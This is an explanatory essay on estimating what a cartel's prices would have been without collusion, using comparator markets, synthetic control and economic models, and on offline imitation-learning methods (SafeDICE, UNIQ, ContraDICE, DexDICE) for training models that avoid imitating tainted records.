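A seller that joined a cartel on its first day of trading has no record of honest prices. Some other sellers have one, but only from years when costs were much lower. In both cases, a trainer can look for clean records elsewhere using the yardstick method, which takes another similar market, firm or group as the comparator. The simplest version compares average prices. In an example from *Quantifying antitrust damages*, by the consultancy Oxera, five comparator markets have an average price of 10 euros and the cartel's customers paid 12, so the overcharge is 2 euros.

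Using another market's price as the but-for price works only if both markets would have had the same price without the cartel. Suppose a town near the seller in the log has similar shops and no cartel. The town's average price was 28 in the seller's clean period and 38 during the cartel, while the seller's own average rose from 30 to 50. With a plain yardstick, the seller's but-for average during the cartel is 38. The right figure is 40, because the seller charged 2 more than the town when it was competing honestly.

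### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences allows for that gap by comparing changes instead of levels. It assumes that the seller's price would have risen by as much as the town's:

but-for price = 30 + (38 − 28) = 40

The average overcharge is then 50 − 40 = 10, which is correct. The calculation doesn't need the cost column, because costs rose by 10 in both places and the town's price already reflects that. Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric (2019), in *The Difference-in-Differences Approach to the Estimation of Cartel Damage*, see this as the method's main attraction, since a before-after regression needs data on everything that moves prices. In their example, a cartel charges 8 euros while a comparator market charges 6. After the cartel ends, the prices are 10 and 9. The tainted price of 8 euros is lower than the later clean price of 10, but the gap between the two markets has shrunk from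 2 euros to 1, so the overcharge was 1 euro.

Subtracting 10 from every cartel price would preserve the cartel's steeper response to cost, so a trainer has to match individual records. If the town's shops charge 8 + cost, their prices at costs of 25, 30 and 35 are 33, 38 and 43. Adding the usual gap of 2 gives the right targets of 35, 40 and 45. These targets are better supported than those from the before-after method, because the town's shops faced costs of 30 and 35, while the seller's clean records stop at 25.

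### Would the two prices have moved together?

The estimate depends on the common-trend assumption that the two prices would have changed by the same amount without the cartel. Economists can't check this directly because they can't observe what the seller would have charged during the cartel period without collusion. Instead, they look at how the two prices moved when there was no cartel.

Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric describe two ways to check whether the markets were already drifting together or apart. The first is to plot both prices and see whether the gap between them stays constant. The second is a statistical test that the European Commission has used in studying mergers. The analyst estimates the gap in each clean period, after allowing for known influences on price, and fits a line through those gaps over time. If the slope is clearly different from zero, the markets were already drifting.

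In the example, the seller's clean prices are 25, 30 and 35. If the town's were 23, 28 and 33, the gap was always 2 and the slope is zero. Prices of 21, 28 and 35 would give the town the same average of 28, but the gap would have shrunk from 4 to 2 to 0. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the seller's honest price would have averaged 4 less than the town's during the cartel, or 34 instead of 40. A control variable can sometimes restore the common trend, for instance if a new regulation in one town explains the drift.

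Three periods are far too few to test properly whether two markets move together, and even a long series can't prove that they would have kept doing so without the cartel. Markets that moved together for years may have separated during the cartel for reasons unrelated to it. Analysts also often have clean data only from before the cartel or only from after it, and such data is weak evidence about the most distant years of a long cartel.

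The analyst also has to decide whether to compare amounts or percentages. The town's price rose by 10, or about 36%. Raising the seller's price by the same percentage gives 40.7. Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric note that two prices that follow a common trend in amounts will generally not follow one in percentages, and vice versa.

### Petrol in Sherbrooke

In May 2006 Canada's Competition Bureau announced that it was investigating petrol stations in Quebec for price-fixing. In *Conspiracy at the Pump*, Erutku and Hildebrand (2010) compared prices in Sherbrooke, one of the four targeted cities, with prices in Montreal, where there was no evidence of collusion, from roughly a year before the announcement to a year after. Controlling for wholesale prices and the season, they found that Sherbrooke's price fell by 1.75 cents a litre relative to Montreal's after the announcement. They took this fall as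 their estimate of the overcharge, which implies that drivers lost about two million dollars in the cartel's last year. The estimate may be too low because it assumes that collusion no longer affected prices after the announcement, and Harrington showed that former cartel members can have a reason to keep prices high after a cartel ends.

Boyer (2021), in *The Retail Gasoline Price-Fixing Cartel in Québec*, got quite different overcharge estimates for Sherbrooke by changing the comparison city. Boyer was the prosecution's economic expert and used prices from 1998 to 2000 as the clean baseline. After adjustment for taxes and transport costs, Sherbrooke's price had normally been 1.1% above Montreal's but was 2.2% above it in 2005, which implies an overcharge of about 1 cent a litre. Boyer then compared Sherbrooke with Saint-Hyacinthe, which is smaller than Montreal and closer to Sherbrooke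 in size. Sherbrooke had normally been 3.2% cheaper than Saint-Hyacinthe but was 1.7% more expensive in 2005, which implies an overcharge of 4.8 cents a litre. The change of city raised estimated damages for that year from $1.35 million to $6.37 million.

Boyer attributes the difference mainly to unusually low prices in Montreal in late 1998, which make the normal gap look larger than it was. Part of the difference may also come from an inconsistency in the paper, because the calculation uses a normal gap with Saint-Hyacinthe of 3.2%, while a table gives it as 1.9%. Using 1.9%, the overcharge would be about 3.5 cents.

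Quebec City was no use as a comparator because its prices had risen sharply after a price war in 2000, so the cartel cities did not stand out against it. *Understanding Price Wars* (2024) gives evidence that Quebec City's stations began coordinating again after the war, with higher margins than before, and that their pricing came to resemble pricing in the four cartel cities.

Clark and Houde (2014) found something similar across the province. After the investigation became public, margins fell by 30% in the targeted cities and by 15% in other places where prices had followed a similar pattern. An analyst who treated those other places as competitive would have missed about half of the effect. A comparator should therefore resemble the cartel's market in costs and customers, but if its prices also behaved like the cartel's while the cartel was running, that is a reason to suspect collusion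 there too.

### When the comparator shelters under the cartel

A comparator can be tainted even if its sellers never colluded. When a cartel raises its prices, some of its customers turn to outsiders, who can then charge more too. This is called the umbrella effect, and Compass Lexecon (2025) notes that outsiders may benefit from it without knowing that a cartel exists.

Suppose some of the seller's customers began shopping in the nearby town, and the town's average price during the cartel reached 40 instead of 38. The but-for price becomes 30 + 12 = 42, and the overcharge appears to be 8 instead of 10, although the town's shops did nothing wrong.

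The best-documented case involves milk for Texas schools. *A Study of Umbrella Damages from Bid-Rigging* (Caoui, 2021) examined contracts from 1980 to 1992, when dairies around Dallas and Fort Worth were rigging bids. Pure Milk, the largest dairy outside the cartel, was based further south in Waco, where it mostly bid against honest rivals, but it sometimes bid against the cartel in the north. After allowing for distance, contract size, the price of raw milk and other differences, Caoui found that Pure Milk bid 6.2% higher where it faced the cartel. A second method, which compared each of those bids with bids for similar contracts elsewhere, gave a less certain estimate of 6.8%.

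Pure Milk did not need to know about the cartel to bid higher in the north. Officials announced the bids publicly, so the firm could see that its rivals there usually bid high and that it could win without going so low. Caoui also simulated what competitive bids would have been, and found that when Pure Milk won in cartel territory, the school district lost at least 35% of what it would have lost by buying from the cartel. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that buyers in this position can claim compensation from cartel members, while American courts have disagreed on the question.

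In a bidding model's training data, Pure Milk's records from the Waco area would be clean and those from the cartel's territory would be tainted, even though the firm was honest in both. A trainer who labels records by firm would miss this difference.

Choosing a more distant comparator market reduces the risk that the cartel affected it too. Boyer considered Montreal suitable partly because it was too large for cartels in small cities to affect its market. But a distant market is more likely to differ in other ways, which makes it less plausible that the two markets share a common trend.

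### Convenient comparators and synthetic control

Whoever chooses the comparator also has considerable control over the estimate. For example, two more towns might have honest sellers who face the same costs as the seller in the log.

| | Clean, cost 15 | Clean, cost 20 | Clean, cost 25 | Cartel, cost 25 | Cartel, cost 30 | Cartel, cost 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 25 | 30 | 35 | 44 | 50 | 56 |
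| Town A | 23 | 29 | 35 | 35 | 41 | 47 |
| Town B | 27 | 31 | 35 | 35 | 39 | 43 |
| Half A, half B | 25 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

Town A's average rises by 12 between the two periods, which gives a but-for average of 42. Town B's average rises by 8, which gives 38. A firm that wanted higher prices from its next pricing model could choose Town A and truthfully describe it as a similar town without a cartel.

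Gilbert, in *Testing for Price-Fixing Effects*, points out that difference-in-differences leaves less room for this kind of selection in one respect, because the analyst needs fewer explanatory factors. The analyst still has to choose a comparator, and the method is hardest to manipulate when few plausible comparators exist. Gilbert also suggests that different methods should give similar answers before anyone relies on them.

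Synthetic control uses a weighted average of several markets instead of a single market. Economists call the candidate markets the donor pool. A program chooses weights so that the average follows the affected market as closely as possible before the misconduct, then applies the same weights afterwards. Here, equal weights reproduce the seller's clean prices exactly. The weighted average then gives targets of 35, 40 and 45, and neither town alone would have given all three.

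Analysts check the result by running the method on markets where nothing happened. *Do price reductions attract customers in urban public transport?* (2021) estimated the effect of a fare cut at one transport company, TPG, then repeated the analysis for each of the other companies as if it had cut its fares. If the estimated effects are large at companies that changed nothing, a large effect at TPG is weak evidence that the fare cut mattered. For a price log, a trainer could run the same check on towns that never had a cartel. Their honest prices are known, so the check also shows how far off a typical target is likely to be.

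Someone still decides which towns enter the donor pool. *Splash! Robustifying Donor Pools for Policy Studies* (Greathouse, Bayani and Coupet, 2023) warns that choosing them by expert judgement can bias the estimate, especially when there are many candidates, and compares ways of having an algorithm choose instead. The choice of software can matter too. In simulations for *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), versions of the method that correspond to the default settings of two popular statistics packages differed in accuracy, although they did about equally well in several scenarios. And with only three clean periods and dozens of towns, many sets of weights would match the clean prices perfectly but give different estimates for the cartel years.

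Synthetic control doesn't remove umbrella effects either, because the average can include a town subject to them. Dropping every town that might be affected may leave a poor match. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) illustrates this with German reunification, which may have affected Austria's economy as well as West Germany's. Leaving West Germany out when constructing a synthetic Austria gives an implausibly favourable estimate of the effect on Austria.

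The paper's solution is to keep the affected places and solve for all the effects together. Suppose the cartel raised the seller's price by O and a sheltered neighbour's by U. The synthetic version of the seller gives the neighbour a weight of 50%, with the rest on unaffected towns, and the measured gap is 9. The synthetic version of the neighbour gives the seller a weight of 40%, and the measured gap is −2. Each gap is the place's own effect minus the part that entered its comparator:

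O − 0.5 × U = 9

U − 0.4 × O = −2

The solution is O = 10 and U = 2, so the method recovers the full overcharge and also measures the umbrella effect. This works because the weights come from the period before the cartel, when neither price was distorted. The method still needs some unaffected towns, and the trainer has to know which towns the umbrella effect might have reached.

### Another group as the yardstick

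When the misconduct is discrimination, the natural comparator is often a group that the decision-maker treated better. Giving everyone in the worse-treated group the other group's average would erase individual differences. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, keep those differences by preserving each person's rank. They call this adjustment warping and use it to approximate the fictitious, normatively desired world, in which gender has no effect on the outcome.

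In a hypothetical example, a bank has set lower credit limits for women than for men of the same age, and the trainer wants a target for a 40-year-old woman with a limit of 4,400.

1. Fit one model to the women's records and another to the men's, each predicting the limit from age. At 40, the models predict 4,000 for women and 6,000 for men.
2. Subtract each person's predicted limit from the actual one. This woman's remainder is 400.
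3. Find her rank among the women. If there are five women with remainders of −800, −300, 0, 400 and 700, she is fourth from the bottom, at the 80% point.
4. Find the man at the same rank. If the men's remainders are −1,500, −500, 0, 500 and 1,500, the fourth is 500.
5. Add that remainder to the men's prediction at her age. The target is 6,000 + 500 = 6,500.

Adding the average gap of 2,000 would have given her 6,400. Warping gives slightly more because limits vary more among men, so fourth place is further above the average.

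If gender also affected the inputs to the decision, such as savings, the method warps those first and then puts the warped values into the men's model for the final outcome. A new applicant's data must go through the same steps, so the bank needs each applicant's gender when the model runs, even though the trained model doesn't take gender as an input. A trainer who wants to remove only the bank's own bias, and not earlier causes of unequal savings, could warp the credit limits alone.

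The method assumes that the causal diagram is correct and that the trainer has measured any common causes of the warped variables and the outcome. It also assumes that the woman who ranked fourth among women would have held the equivalent place in a fair system. The data can't confirm any of these assumptions, and the last could be false if the bank was harshest on its best female applicants, since their low ranks would then be part of the discrimination.

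Bothmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated credit data, where they knew what the fair world looked like. Across 1,000 runs, the average gap between men's and women's predicted chances of being a good credit risk fell from 0.112 to almost zero. The method ranked individuals in close to the true order, with an average correlation of 0.89. When they deliberately left one arrow out of the diagram, so that the method ignored an effect of gender on age, the gap fell from 0.172 to 0.036, which means about a fifth of it remained.

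They also applied the method to 1,000 real German credit records, using a diagram they chose for illustration. Predictions for young women rose most. For one 22-year-old, the method raised the predicted chance of being a good risk from 0.58 to 0.79 and changed her record from having small savings to not having them. Her actual savings had not changed, so a bank that relies on the warped record is making a decision about fairness and can't treat 0.79 as a forecast of whether she will repay.

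The choice of benchmark group also matters. Warping men's records to women's levels removed the gender gap about as well as the reverse, but shifted the predictions for everyone. The researchers regard both choices as equally valid for removing the effect of gender, and suggest warping the smaller group towards the larger because the larger has more data. A trainer would still have to determine whether the benchmark group was treated acceptably. If the bank's limits for men were recklessly high, warping women's records to men's levels would give women recklessly high limits too.

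The same steps could supply targets for prices, although this is an inference from the method. For the cartel sale at a cost of 30 and a price of 53, the target was 40 or 43, depending on whether the trainer kept the unexplained 3. Warping would replace the 3 with the clean remainder at the same rank. If honest prices varied half as much as the cartel's, that remainder would be 1.5 and the target would be 41.5.

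### When nothing is clean

Some cartels cover a whole country for as long as the product has existed. There is then no period, town or group with competitive prices to use as a comparison, so the trainer has to derive those prices from an economic model. NERA, an economics consultancy, describes three steps: specify demand, costs and the way firms compete; set the model's parameters so that it reproduces what happened; and simulate the market without the cartel.

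Take two firms with a unit cost of 30. Each one's sales depend on both prices:

q = 70 − 3 × own price + 2 × rival's price

This is the market of the two former cartel members described earlier, with all quantities divided by five. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r earns (p − 30) × (70 − 3p + 2r). If it raises its price by a small amount, it gains that amount on every unit it still sells but loses three units of sales for each 1 of price, along with the margin on them. At the best price the two effects balance:

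70 − 3p + 2r = 3 × (p − 30), so p = (160 + 2r) ÷ 6

If the rival charges 50, the firm does best by charging 43.3. The rival's best reply is 41.1, and prices keep falling until neither firm can gain by changing its price. At that point p = r, so 4p = 160 and both charge 40, which is the competitive price.

A cartel chooses one price, p, for both firms. Each then sells 70 − p, and their joint profit, 2 × (p − 30) × (70 − p), is highest when 70 − p = p − 30, so both charge 50. The cartel price is higher because a firm that raises its price alone loses some customers to its rival, whereas the cartel loses only the customers who stop buying altogether.

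A trainer would have to work backwards from the cartel's records, which show a cost of 30, a price of 50 and sales of 20 per firm. If the trainer assumes straight-line demand and a cartel that maximised joint profit, they can infer that each firm's sales fall by 1 when both prices rise by 1. They can't infer how many sales a firm would lose by raising its price alone, because the two firms' prices always moved together. All four markets in this table have the same cartel price and sales.

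| Sales lost per 1 of own price | Sales gained per 1 of rival's price | Competitive price | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 43.3 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| 9 | 8 | 34 | 16 |

The target therefore depends heavily on how easily customers switch, and evidence about that has to come from elsewhere, such as a brief price war or a period when one firm's deliveries failed. Customers can respond far more strongly when one seller raises its price than when all sellers do. Boyer cites estimates that a 1% rise in petrol prices everywhere reduces purchases by 0.04% to 0.4% in the short term, while a single station that raises its price by 1% can lose 18% of its sales.

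The competitive price also depends on how firms compete. The two firms above choose prices and sell whatever customers want. If they instead chose how much to produce and let prices adjust, the same demand would give a competitive price of 45. The trainer should use whichever description fits the industry, and try both if that is unclear.

The cartel may also have been less effective than the model assumes. According to NERA's summary, it can be unrealistic to assume that members maximise joint profit when they differ, and a model of bargaining among them may fit better. Suppose a firm still loses three sales when it alone raises its price by 1, but only 0.5 when both firms do. If a perfect cartel would have charged 60 and this one managed only 50, the competitive price is 38.6. In this example, misjudging the cartel's strength causes a smaller error than misjudging how easily customers switch.

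### Getting the other rows right

So far the model has given only the target at a cost of 30. Solving it again at costs of 25 and 35 exposes another assumption, the shape of the demand curve.

| Cost | Right target | Target with straight-line demand | Cartel price in the log | Cartel price with straight-line demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | 36.25 | 44 | 47.5 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
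| 35 | 45 | 43.75 | 56 | 52.5 |

The model assumes straight-line demand, under which competing firms pass on only three-quarters of a rise in cost, so its targets are too high when costs are low and too low when costs are high. A trainer wouldn't know the right targets but could compare the last two columns. In the log, the cartel raises its price by 6 for each increase of 5 in cost, while the model predicts a rise of 2.5. This mismatch means that either demand has a different shape or something else changed between the rows.

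In another model, a firm's sales fall by a fixed percentage for each unit it adds to its price, so each firm's best margin is the same at every cost. Setting the margins to match the prices at a cost of 30 gives competitive prices of 35, 40 and 45, which are exactly right, and cartel prices of 45, 50 and 55, which are much closer to the log. The tainted rows can therefore help to choose between models, even though nobody should copy their prices. A good fit to those rows doesn't prove that the model is right about competition, since two models may give the same cartel prices but different competitive ones.

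Courts have accepted models with similar gaps. In November 2025, a Stuttgart court hearing a case about a bathroom fittings cartel used a simulation to estimate how much of the overcharge the cartel's direct customers had passed on to their own customers. According to NERA, the result depended on the curvature of demand, which the court assumed because it is hard to estimate.

The main uncertainty in Caoui's study of school milk was how the cartel chose which member would win a contract, so Caoui calculated results for two extremes, one in which the member with the lowest costs always won and one in which the cartel picked at random. The estimated rise in price when Pure Milk won ranged from 1.6% to 6.4%. Caoui estimated the firms' costs from bids in Waco and San Antonio, where there was no cartel, and used them to model the market where the cartel operated. *Bridging Quasi-Experimental and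 Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers* (2025) combines comparison markets and economic modelling more formally. It gives more weight to comparison markets whose prices moved like those of the affected routes before a merger, then uses the weighted data to estimate a model of competition.

A trainer can copy both habits by reporting the target under each plausible set of assumptions and looking for any clean record that narrows the range. In the two-firm market, one trustworthy price could be enough. If an old invoice shows that the firms charged 40 at a cost of 30 while they were competing, and demand has not changed since, only the second row of the switching-rate table fits.

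## Training a model to imitate the good records and avoid the bad

A trainer with the six-row log now has three clean prices, three cartel prices and but-for targets of 35, 40 and 45. The trainer could replace the cartel prices with the targets. Machine learning researchers have mostly tried dropping the bad records, giving them less weight or pushing the model away from them instead. These methods don't require an estimate of what the seller should have charged.

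### Four objectives

*SynIL* (2026) points out that behavioural cloning is sensitive to bad records because it weights every record equally. Each alternative changes the squared-error formula differently.

| Method | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Drop | Σ over clean records of (aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ))² |
| Weight | Σ over all records of wⱼ × (aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ))² |
| Replace | Σ over clean records of (aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ))² + Σ over tainted records of (âⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ))² |
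| Repel | Σ over clean records of (aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ))² − λ × Σ over tainted records of (aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ))² |

As before, sⱼ is the situation, aⱼ the recorded action and f(sⱼ, θ) the model's action. The weight wⱼ is lower for records that look worse, âⱼ is the but-for target, and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly training pushes the model away from tainted actions.

Dropping, weighting and repelling differ only in the weight they give a tainted record, which is zero, positive or negative respectively. The next table shows the results when the trainer fits a straight line to the six rows and gives each clean row a weight of 1.

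| Weight on each cartel row | Method | Price at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain copying | 48.2 |
| 0.1 | Weighting | 44.0 |
| 0 | Dropping | 40 |
| −0.01 | Repelling | 39.2 |
| −0.05 | Repelling | 34.1 |
| −0.1 | Repelling | 6.2 |
| −0.13 | Repelling | No best line exists |

Giving the cartel rows a weight of 0.1 reduces the overcharge only from 10 to 4, because those rows have high costs and strongly affect the slope. A more flexible model could do worse. Only one record has a cost of 30, and a model that fits it exactly will charge 50 at that cost, however small the record's positive weight.

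With a weight of −0.1 on the cartel prices, the model sets a price of 6.2 for goods that cost 30. At −0.13, moving the fitted line further from the cartel prices always improves the training score more than the worse fit to the clean prices reduces it, so training pushes the line away without limit.

### Why 60 is as far from 50 as 40 is

When the cost is 30, the cartel charges 50. The squared distance from that price is 100 whether the model charges 40 or 60, and a price of 70 scores better than either because it is further away. The line in the table moved down only because the clean rows already held it below the cartel's prices. Without those rows, the objective would not favour 40 over 60.

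A trainer who knows that the cartel raised prices can build that knowledge into training, for instance by penalising the model only when it charges 50 or more. This penalty rules out 60 without an estimate of the honest price. But it allows 49 as well as 40, and ruling out 49 requires someone to estimate a lower ceiling.

### Learning how much weight a record deserves

Weighting requires some measure of how bad a record looks. In 2022 Haoran Xu and colleagues proposed discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), which trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell two sets of records apart. The original needed a few records known to be good and many unlabelled ones. Later researchers reversed the method to start from known bad records. In the version that *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) used for comparison, the discriminator gives each record a score D between 0 and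 1, higher if it resembles the bad ones, and the record's weight is 1 − D.

Suppose a much larger log contains unlabelled sales made when the seller's cost was 30, with 60% at a price of 50 and 40% at 40. Investigators have labelled a few cartel sales, all at 50. In the simplest case, an ideal discriminator gives a price of 50 the score D = η × 100% ÷ 60%, where η is a setting that should equal the share of cartel sales in the unlabelled log. If η is 0.6, D is 1 and the cartel price gets no weight in training. If η is 0.3, D is 0.5 and the cartel price keeps half its weight. A trainer rarely knows the true share, and trying several settings on real customers would be costly.

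The actual discriminator also takes the policy's current probability of each action as an input. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) notes that the discriminator may therefore fail to estimate how often each action occurs. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) says that discriminators also overfit easily, and adds counterfactual records to the training data to counter this. This closely resembles replacement, but it is meant to improve imitation, not to remove misconduct.

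Burnwal and colleagues' own method needs labels only for whole runs, such as a complete courier trip. It learns a risk score for each action by comparing groups of known bad runs with equally large groups of unlabelled ones. A larger unlabelled group is more likely to include a good run, which lowers the group's average risk. If 10% of unlabelled runs are good, the chance of including at least one is 10% for a group of one, 81% for a group of 16 and 99.9% for a group of 64.

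The trainer can then drop every run whose total risk R exceeds a limit, or weight each run by exp(−R/β), where a smaller β is stricter. Using 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones, Burnwal and colleagues trained models that behaved more safely than those trained with the alternatives, including DWBC, in all three simulated speed-limit tasks and one of three navigation tasks. In one of the other navigation tasks, an older preference-based method was safer.

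### Subtracting bad behaviour

*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead works out what remains of the unlabelled log after removing the bad behaviour. Like DWBC's reversed version, it needs a few runs labelled bad and a large unlabelled log that includes good ones.

Let U(s, a) be the frequency with which situation s and action a occur together in the unlabelled log, B(s, a) their frequency in bad behaviour, and d(s, a) their frequency if the model were making the decisions. A common measure of how far d is from B is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

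KL(d, B) = Σ d(s, a) × log(d(s, a) ÷ B(s, a))

Jang and colleagues warn that training is very unstable if the model avoids bad behaviour in the obvious way, by making this divergence as large as possible. The divergence has no upper limit. If the cartel never charged 60, B is zero at that price, and a model that sometimes charges 60 has an infinite divergence from the cartel.

They avoid the problem by giving the model something to imitate. If a share α of the unlabelled log is bad, the frequencies in the good part must be (U − αB) ÷ (1 − α), so SafeDICE uses this objective:

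minimise over d: KL(d, (U − αB) ÷ (1 − α))

In the larger log, α is 0.6. The frequency of 50 in the good part is then (0.6 − 0.6 × 1) ÷ 0.4 = 0, and the frequency of 40 is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. If the trainer guessed that α was 0.8, the frequency of 50 would be −1, which is impossible. SafeDICE sets α to the smallest value of U ÷ B found anywhere, which is the largest share that never produces a negative frequency. Here that is 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6, which is correct. The method works if bad actors often do something that good ones almost never do. If honest sellers sometimes charged 50 for urgent orders, the method would overestimate α and remove those sales too.

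Once α is set, the optimisation is convex, so it has no false low points where training could get stuck. This makes it much more reliable than maximising a divergence. In later tests by other researchers, however, SafeDICE often did little better than plain copying.

### Moving away from bad behaviour

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, ran some of those tests. They argued that SafeDICE depends too heavily on the quality of the unlabelled log, and they returned to the idea of moving as far as possible from the bad behaviour. UNIQ needs the same labels as SafeDICE. It learns a policy π together with an invented reward r:

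minimise over π and r: E_B[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r)

E_B[r] is the average reward for the bad behaviour, and E_π[r] is the average reward for the model's own behaviour. H(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are, and ψ(r) regularises the reward. Training therefore looks for a reward function that gives bad behaviour a low reward and a policy that earns a high reward under that function.

To solve this, UNIQ replaces r with a function Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. For any given Q, the best policy is unique and has a simple formula. But the objective is neither convex nor concave in Q, so training may not find the best solution.

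The main tests used simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. The unlabelled logs combined 1,600 unsafe runs with 1,600, 400 or 100 safe ones. UNIQ had the fewest violations in all 12 settings and stayed within the safety limit in five of them, while the other five methods exceeded it in every setting. The results for a button-pressing task with 400 safe runs show the drawback.

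| Method | Task score | Violations (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all unlabelled runs | 29.2 | 118.7 |
| DWBC | 28.3 | 113.2 |
| SafeDICE | 28.8 | 114.6 |
| UNIQ | 10.3 | 19.1 |
| Cloning safe runs only | 16.4 | 29.1 |

The last row shows the result of dropping the bad records when every label is right. UNIQ was safer but scored about a third less, probably because it avoided useful actions along with unsafe ones. In a simpler task, a simulated cheetah had to stay under a speed limit. Given a single bad run to learn from, UNIQ had no violations, compared with 575.5 for SafeDICE, and scored only slightly less.

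Hoang and colleagues also tried training on the bad runs alone, but the results were inconsistent and the model did not learn a correct policy. UNIQ needs the good runs in the unlabelled log to learn what to do instead.

### Using good and bad examples together

The same three researchers and a fourth then developed a method that also uses known good behaviour. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, call it ContraDICE. It needs a few good runs, a few bad ones and a large unlabelled log. With G(s, a) as the frequency of each situation and action in good behaviour, the objective is:

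minimise over d: KL(d, G) − λ × KL(d, B)

Subtracting a divergence caused trouble before, but here the first term can hold it in check. Written out, the objective is the sum over all situations and actions of:

(1 − λ) × d × log d − d × log G + λ × d × log B

The function d × log d is convex, and the other two terms are linear in d. The whole objective is therefore convex as long as λ is at most 1, that is, as long as avoiding the bad records counts no more than imitating the good ones. The method generally performed poorly when adapted to larger values of λ.

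Take a single decision at a cost of 30, with three possible prices. The seller sometimes charges 50 honestly, for urgent orders.

| Price | Good records | Cartel records | Policy with λ = 0 | Policy with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 5% | 60% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 35% | 90% | 35% | 1.8% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.7% |

The policy settles on 40 rather than 60 because of the good records, since each price makes up 5% of the cartel records. But it almost stops charging 50, even though more than a third of honest sales were at that price. The extra charge for urgent orders largely disappears because it looks like the cartel's price. A trainer could reduce this problem by including urgency in the recorded situation.

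Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 data sets covering simulated walking and running, robot hands and a kitchen task. Each set had one good run and either 10 or 25 bad ones. Scores range from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

| Method | Labelled runs it used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the good run | Good | 2.9 |
| Cloning the unlabelled log | None | 26.4 |
| DWBC, adapted by the researchers | Good and bad | 9.2 |
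| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| ContraDICE without bad runs | Good | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

The bad runs added about 15 points. In these tasks, adding two to five bad runs helped roughly as much as adding one good run, and with three to five good runs the method did about as well without any bad ones. SafeDICE was at a disadvantage because it could not use the good run.

The bad runs in these tests also came from random, mediocre or otherwise imperfect performers, whereas cartel pricing is competent and profitable. UNIQ's button tasks are closer to cartel pricing, since the unsafe runs in the task shown above scored nearly twice as much as the safe ones. Hoang and colleagues assume that the good and bad labels are correct, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

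### Staying within what safe actors did

Another way to avoid a runaway objective is to restrict which actions the model may take. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, start with one set of safe but possibly slow runs and another of effective but possibly unsafe ones. A courier company could use its careful drivers for one and its fastest for the other. With P(s, a) as the frequencies in the effective runs and S(s, a) as those in the safe runs, the objective is:

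minimise over d: KL(d, P), with d(s, a) = 0 wherever S(s, a) = 0

The model imitates the fast drivers, but uses only actions that careful drivers also took in the same situation. How often the careful drivers took those actions doesn't matter, so the model doesn't have to copy their slowness.

In 38 simulated tasks, with ten runs of each kind, DexDICE met the safety limit in 31 and was the best or joint-best safe method in 19. Cloning after filtering out apparently unsafe records met the limit in 19 tasks. A method that tried to match both the safe runs and the effective ones met it in 32 but was best in nine. On a real robot, DexDICE reached the goal without a violation in all ten trials, taking 16.9 seconds on average. Cloning only the safe runs succeeded eight times and took 36.0 seconds.

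The method performed poorly when it had only two safe runs or when the two sets had almost no behaviour in common. The objective is convex, but Seo and colleagues prove their safety guarantee for an ideal policy, and the trained policy can still take unsafe actions.

The method can also bias prices upward, even within the honest range. If honest prices at a cost of 25 ranged from 33 to 37 and the cartel supplied the "effective" records, the model would tend towards the honest prices that the cartel also charged, probably the highest ones. Such a price may be legal, but it isn't what the seller would have charged without the cartel.

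### Actions that nobody logged

SafeDICE, UNIQ, ContraDICE and DexDICE all finish with weighted behavioural cloning, whatever they calculate first. They give weights to recorded actions and train the policy to imitate them. This keeps the model from choosing actions absent from the records, such as a price of 1,000, but it also means the methods can learn the right action only if someone has already taken it.

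The six-row log has no honest prices at costs of 30 and 35, so SafeDICE would have nothing left to imitate there after subtracting the cartel's prices. A weighted model could extend its pricing rule from lower costs, but the weights add no evidence that the rule is right at 30 and 35.

Replacement puts a price of 40 into the training data where the cost is 30, and it can draw on outside evidence such as prices in a similar town. It is also more precise, since a trainer can change a courier's recorded speed from 35 to 30 and leave the steering as it was. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that a run UNIQ treats as bad may include good actions. However, at the lower speed the car would have been somewhere else a minute later, so the records that follow may need correcting too.

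The drawback of this precision is that the model learns any error in the targets. With the single-dummy regression's targets of 35.5, 41 and 46.5, a straight-line model sets a price of 40.9 at a cost of 30. More tainted records don't help if the same mistake affects all their targets. But dropping tainted records doesn't protect against a wrong label. If the first cartel row is wrongly labelled clean, the straight-line model sets a price of 46.5 whether the trainer drops the other two rows or replaces their prices with targets estimated from the same data.

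### Matching the method to the log

None of these papers compares its method with but-for targets, so we can only infer which approach is better. Dropping the tainted records is still hard to improve on when there are plenty of relevant clean ones. Hoang and colleagues found that a method that discards irrelevant records could outperform ContraDICE's good-only version in the walking and running tasks when it had enough good runs.

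If few records are known to be clean but the log probably contains many other honest decisions, a combined method such as ContraDICE can use a few labelled examples to find them. For most tasks, ContraDICE's unlabelled logs contained 30 or 100 expert runs. If the log contains no other honest decisions, the trainer needs targets from another market or an economic model.

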